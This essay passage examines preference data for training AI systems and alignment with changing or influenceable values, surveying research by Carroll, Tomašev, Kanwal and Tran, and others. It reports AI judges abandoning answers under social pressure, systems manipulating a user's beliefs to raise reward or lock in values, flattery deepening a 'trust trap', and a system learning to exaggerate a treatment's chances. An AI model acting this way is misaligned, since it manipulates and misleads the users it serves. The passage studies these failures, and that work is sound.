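Developers can also have another AI system make the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, contrasts HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback, a large dataset that AI systems rated at lower cost. In another approach, developers write principles or a marking scheme for an AI judge to apply.

Researchers writing in 2026 still consider human preference data important. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human values. Ghafouri and colleagues say preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, though they accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to AI-generated training data and to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Computers can check proofs and programs, but they have no comparable way to check whether an answer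 about euthanasia is fair.

An AI judge can give in to social pressure even though it has no contract to lose. Wu asked AI models to choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

Written principles can also change meaning when someone turns them into marking schemes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had an AI system write a scheme for each. The scheme for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small language model on each scheme and on its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test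 cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The difference is small, given that the team had picked the values most likely to cause inappropriate agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. But the result shows that a developer can introduce a bias towards agreement without consulting any annotators.

### Was annotation meant to measure values?

Developers can reply that annotators judge qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and that nobody meant their choices to measure moral values. This is a good defence for many prompts. If only one of two answers contains working code, it hardly matters what the annotator's political views are or whether she would share them with the client. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better.

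The defence is weaker for prompts about contested values. Suppose two answers to a question about euthanasia are equally accurate and well written, but one leans in favour and the other against. If 60% of annotators choose the answer in favour, the reward model will score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would get the same lead if 60% had chosen it for being slightly clearer. The formula gives each answer a single score, which reflects whatever influenced the annotators, whether or not the developer meant to ask about it. Even judging an answer's quality can require a moral view. For example, whether the neutral reply about Kanye West is good or evasive depends on whether the question deserves neutrality.

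*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) takes the opposite approach and focuses on value-laden prompts. It asks people about their values, has them rate answers, and records who they are, so researchers can see whose preferences a model would learn. This addresses the problem of unrepresentative annotators better than most datasets do. But Ghafouri and colleagues found PRISM participants giving different scores to identical answers, and participants could still have hidden opinions from the researchers.

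A company could instead accept the defence and apply it consistently. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and deciding the annotators' role for each one. On contested topics, the company could write its own policy and hire people to apply it, openly treating them as extensions of its judgment. It would then not need to worry about what they privately think of euthanasia, but it could not claim that the resulting system reflects what people value.

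## What should an AI system learn from values that change with norms?

Even if annotators represented the public, had settled views and reported them honestly, their choices would show only what people value under present norms. An assistant trained on the sincere opinions of Stockholm's residents in 2005 would have learned that a city should not charge drivers, but one trained on their opinions in 2011 would have learned that it should.

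An assistant may also change the values it learns from. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which losing access to Facebook before the 2018 US election made people less politically polarised. None of these experiments shows a norm changing, but a system that moves millions of people in the same direction could plausibly change what they expect of one another.

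### Rewards that change

Most training methods assume a fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the AI system might do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They start from a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system receives a reward R(s, a, s′). They then add θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how she judges outcomes, including her beliefs and moods as well as her values. The reward becomes

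R_θ(s, a, s′)

and the system's action can change θ as well as s. Two versions of the same person may now score the same action differently, and the model does not specify whose score counts.

In their main example, Bob starts out not believing in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. If it shows him the content, he is a believer at the next step; if it leaves him alone, he is a sceptic. As a sceptic, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown the content at −100. As a believer, he values being shown the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. In either state, he would also apply his current scores to his life in the other state.

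Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts. The table applies them to three steps, starting with Bob as a sceptic.

| Whose judgment counts | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 | Shows them |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Shows them |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
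| Bob's at present, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's as it would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each moment, with influence forbidden | 30 | Forbidden | Leaves him alone |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Allowed | Forbidden | Leaves him alone |
| That of one Bob, chosen in advance | 30 (sceptic) or −300 (believer) | −300 (sceptic) or 300 (believer) | Depends on the choice |

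In the first row, the system loses 100 on the first step, while Bob is still a sceptic, and gains 100 on each of the next two. In the second row, it loses nothing because Bob no longer dislikes the content by the time the system is scored.

The five methods that leave Bob alone seem to get his case right. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to keep giving them even when she is tired. Because the numbers are the same, the five methods that protect Bob from manipulation also leave Diana on the couch, and the two that get her to exercise would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

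A formula that uses only the scores can't treat Bob and Diana differently, because their scores are identical. If we think the two cases differ, it must be because of something the scores leave out, such as the conspiracy theories being false or Diana having asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues are not even sure the trainer should nudge her, since she may be entitled to some peace.

The moment-by-moment method needs a scale that Bob and the believer he would become both have to use honestly. Someone could object that Bob should rate the first exposure at −1,000 if he dreads becoming a believer, and the method would then favor leaving him alone. But the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Pettigrew's weighting of past, present and future selves needs such a scale too.

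A system that judges by a person's starting values can also keep him from changing them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his values, it will keep showing them to him, and if he begins to doubt them, it will try to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system every few months might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time. Serving starting values can also make someone miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life, and a system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

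The choice also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Over two steps, the moment-by-moment method scores leaving Bob alone at 20 and converting him at 0, so it leaves him alone. It converts him only when it looks at least three steps ahead. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that if an irreversible change would raise a person's average reward in the long run, a system that maximises her moment-by-moment rewards will bring it about, provided it looks far enough ahead. But a short horizon isn't safe either, because a system that optimises only for the next click will keep serving clickbait, which pleases readers at first but loses their trust later.

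Some current methods resemble the first two rows. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to judging by people's values at each moment, and that standard RLHF comes close to judging by their final values, because annotators rate answers after reading them. The RLHF comparison seems strained for a single short answer, which is unlikely to change an annotator's values before she rates it, but it is more convincing for long conversations.

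The examples show that each method can fail, but not how often, because the people and scores in them are invented. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could also stand for a society's combined preferences. In Stockholm, judging by initial values would have ruled out the toll in 2005, and judging by final values would have favoured it. A rule that required both the initial and the final majority to agree to any change would have blocked the toll in 2005 and its abolition in 2011.

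### How an assistant could slow a change of values

Bob's system changes him quickly and on purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, model the opposite danger, an assistant that holds people back because it remembers what they used to value. Their model represents three things as points in the same space. V is what a user values, M is the assistant's record of what she values, and E is the set of values that would suit present conditions best. Without social influence and random variation, the equations are

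dV/dt = w(E − V) + a(M − V)

dM/dt = k(V − M)

As the user learns from experience, her values move towards E at rate w. Conversations with the assistant also move them towards its record, with strength a. The record moves towards her values at rate k, so when k is low, it is slow to reflect changes in them.

Suppose conditions change steadily at speed d. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind E. By the second equation, the record must then trail the user by d/k. Putting that into the first equation gives the distance between the user and conditions:

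E − V = d(1 + a/k)/w

This matches the result Tomašev and colleagues derive. If a is 0.3 and k is 0.1, the user's lag is four times what it would be if the assistant had no influence on her. With their default settings of 0.05 for w and 0.002 for d, her lag rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

She would have little reason to notice. The gap between her values and the assistant's record of them is d/k, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her. In the model, people decide whether to use the assistant based on how well it matches their values, so with the default settings she would still use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding even this small gap.

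The equations also cover sudden changes. If conditions jump once and then stay fixed, a user without an assistant closes half the distance in about 14 steps, while one with an assistant needs about 52 when a is 0.3 and k is 0.1. In a simulation with a large jump, users under weak influence soon recovered, while those under strong influence were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. Everyone would eventually catch up if conditions stopped changing, so these equations produce only a delay, although Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in.

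The delay could be more serious if conditions depend on what people value, as social norms do. In an extension of the model, E moves partly under outside pressure, such as new technology, and partly towards the population's average values. If E responds to people as fast as they respond to it, it moves at half the speed outside pressure alone would produce. Adding an assistant with the same a and k reduces this to a fifth. The assistants lead people to hold on to old values, which slows change in institutions.

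In the model, E measures only how well a person's values fit her circumstances, not what people ought to value. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting a social change may sometimes be a moral necessity. By the model's measure, Jayamma's acceptance of her wages at the brick kiln might count as a good fit. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that kept its users' values thirty years behind would benefit both them and their neighbours.

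Much of the model's conclusion also follows directly from its assumptions. Its assistant has information only about the user's past and can influence her only by drawing her back towards it, so more influence always means more delay. A real assistant might tell her how conditions had changed, which would increase w and could leave her less far behind than she would be without an assistant. The paper's equations and simulations can show which quantities matter, but the paper has no human data for estimating a or k.

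Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence and update its record faster when its user's values don't fit current conditions. To do that, it would have to know E, and someone would have to tell it which values fit those conditions. Always updating the record faster avoids this problem. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.6 would cut the user's lag from four times its natural size to one and a half times. But an assistant that quickly adopts a user's latest values will also adopt those she recently got from a scam or another AI system.

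### Who decides which changes are legitimate?

Under several proposals, developers would stop treating people's present preferences as the target. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose training AI systems to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would check these qualities against something other than approval, such as whether forecasts came true or a business plan succeeded. Kazeev and Phan think people want this on reflection, even if they often reward agreement when they rate answers.

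The honesty rule works well for facts, which don't change when norms do. It could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because an honest system can't tell Bob falsehoods but can tell Diana that exercise will do her good. The rule forbids even helpful lies. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system judged only by results might learn to exaggerate a treatment's chances, because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it.

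However, accuracy can't decide whether a city should charge drivers. Kazeev and Phan leave such questions to a wide range of "legitimate value tradeoffs", so the problem of changing values remains there. Their lawfulness rule also depends partly on the norm in force, since smoking in a restaurant may be legal one year and illegal the next. They reply that they mean predictable and impartial rules rather than every statute, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. In practice, the developer would decide what the limits require. They base their case on existing research into human error and flattery, not on a trial of such a system. The aspirations people report are also stated preferences, and some people may praise honesty because it is the respectable answer.

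Kanwal and Tran focus on how preferences form. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose five constraints on how they do it:

- a system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments;
- she should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it;
- the system should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone;
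- it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint would not protect Bob, because he looks back with approval once he is a believer, but the fourth would if the conspiracy theories are false. Using several constraints together therefore has an advantage over the single rules in the table. Kanwal and Tran also criticise the rule that every possible self must do at least as well as it would without the system, because that rule would often recommend doing nothing.

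But their own limit on influence is stricter than they seem to intend. It adds up the distance, at every step, between a person's preferences and what those preferences would have been under some baseline. Suppose an assistant moves a woman's support for a practice from 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it stays there. She is 0.1 from the baseline at every step, so the total reaches a limit of 2 after 20 steps, however good the change was. They also describe a limit on the speed of change, but their formula for it caps her distance from the baseline at any moment, so it would block even a slow change that went far enough.

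Kanwal and Tran offer the formulas as a sketch, and these faults look fixable. Choosing the baseline is harder. They admit that how people would develop without the system is an inadequate baseline when that path involves discrimination or addiction. Someone must then decide which paths are harmful, which they say requires further moral commitments. They leave those commitments to designers and institutions. They have not tested the constraints on people.

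*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each of many AI systems should follow norms that people have agreed on for it, and rejects the aim of aligning one powerful system with the combined preferences of humanity. This could explain why we treat Bob and Diana differently. A personal trainer's job includes urging reluctant clients to exercise, but a service that recommends videos has no similar permission to change its users' beliefs. A tutor would likewise have more freedom to challenge a student's opinions than a shopping assistant would to challenge a customer's.

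On this view, the people affected decide which changes are legitimate by agreeing on each system's role. But they agree under present norms, so a village where women can't own land might decide that a legal assistant should not raise the subject. Kazeev and Phan similarly object that when people with harmful values negotiate, they may simply endorse those values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a fair agreement needs the women's consent too, but women who have adapted to the rule might give it.

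The people affected by an assistant can't all meet to negotiate, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) recommends approximating what they would agree to, using methods that take fewer resources. It treats mutual benefit, measured by people's preferences or welfare, as the aim of agreement. If developers measure benefit by preferences, they again rely on values that present norms have shaped. The paper also cites evidence that people use such approximations when their own decisions affect others. This evidence makes the method more realistic, but it doesn't show that people would accept an AI system's guess at what they would have agreed to.

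Developers could also ask people why they made their choices. If one resident opposes a toll because she thinks it won't reduce traffic, and another because he thinks roads should be free, evidence that the toll reduces traffic should change her mind but not his. A developer could ask each of them what they would prefer if a particular belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan think such questions improve on ordinary ratings, but only partly, because people's existing opinions may also shape their answers about imagined facts.

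The evidence from people gives little support for using their reasons to predict how their views will change. Some of Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected, and beliefs about traffic explained little of the change of opinion in Stockholm. Strimling and Eriksson's work on moral arguments suggests that reasons may be more useful for forecasting slow changes. But a developer who collects reasons still has to decide which ones count. For example, they would have to decide whether to respect an objection to a toll that comes only from being used to free roads.

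### The case for present preferences

Each of these proposals lets someone say that a person's present preferences should not guide the system. The strongest reason to keep to present preferences is that other people can check them. If a user says no and a company's assistant goes ahead, the company has plainly overruled her. If the company may appeal to what she would want on reflection, or will want next year, she can't easily prove it wrong. The company may also have a financial interest in the answer. Carroll and colleagues note that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being.

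Present preferences are also easier to find out. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single set of true preferences, and argue that developers could not recover them even if she did. Developers would need either a perfect account of how her answers depart from what she really wants, or a way to question her when she was fully informed, calm and impartial. Present answers have many faults, including the annotation errors that affect preference data, but developers can at least ask the same question again.

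This is a better argument for letting people refuse than for giving them only what they already want. Suppose Jayamma asks an assistant about her wages. It can tell her what the men at the kiln earn and what the law says, and let her decide what to do. She might come to see her pay as unjust, but the assistant would not need to predict that or judge her earlier view defective. It would still influence her by choosing which facts to mention, so keeping to present preferences reduces the developer's power but does not remove it.

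The approach also requires developers to keep asking users what they prefer, because present preferences soon become past ones. An assistant that learned a user's values once and never updated them would create the case Tomašev and colleagues warn about, where k is zero. In their model, the user would fall further behind for as long as conditions kept changing.

Even if an assistant constantly updates its picture of what a person wants, her present preferences may conflict with instructions she gave earlier. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant follows her present preferences and places the order, her earlier instruction is useless just when she needs it. If it refuses, she can't change her mind. She could instead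 agree at the start that she may cancel the instruction with a day's notice. That would protect her from a passing craving and still let her change her mind, though a day may be too short if she is addicted and too long if the instruction was a mistake.
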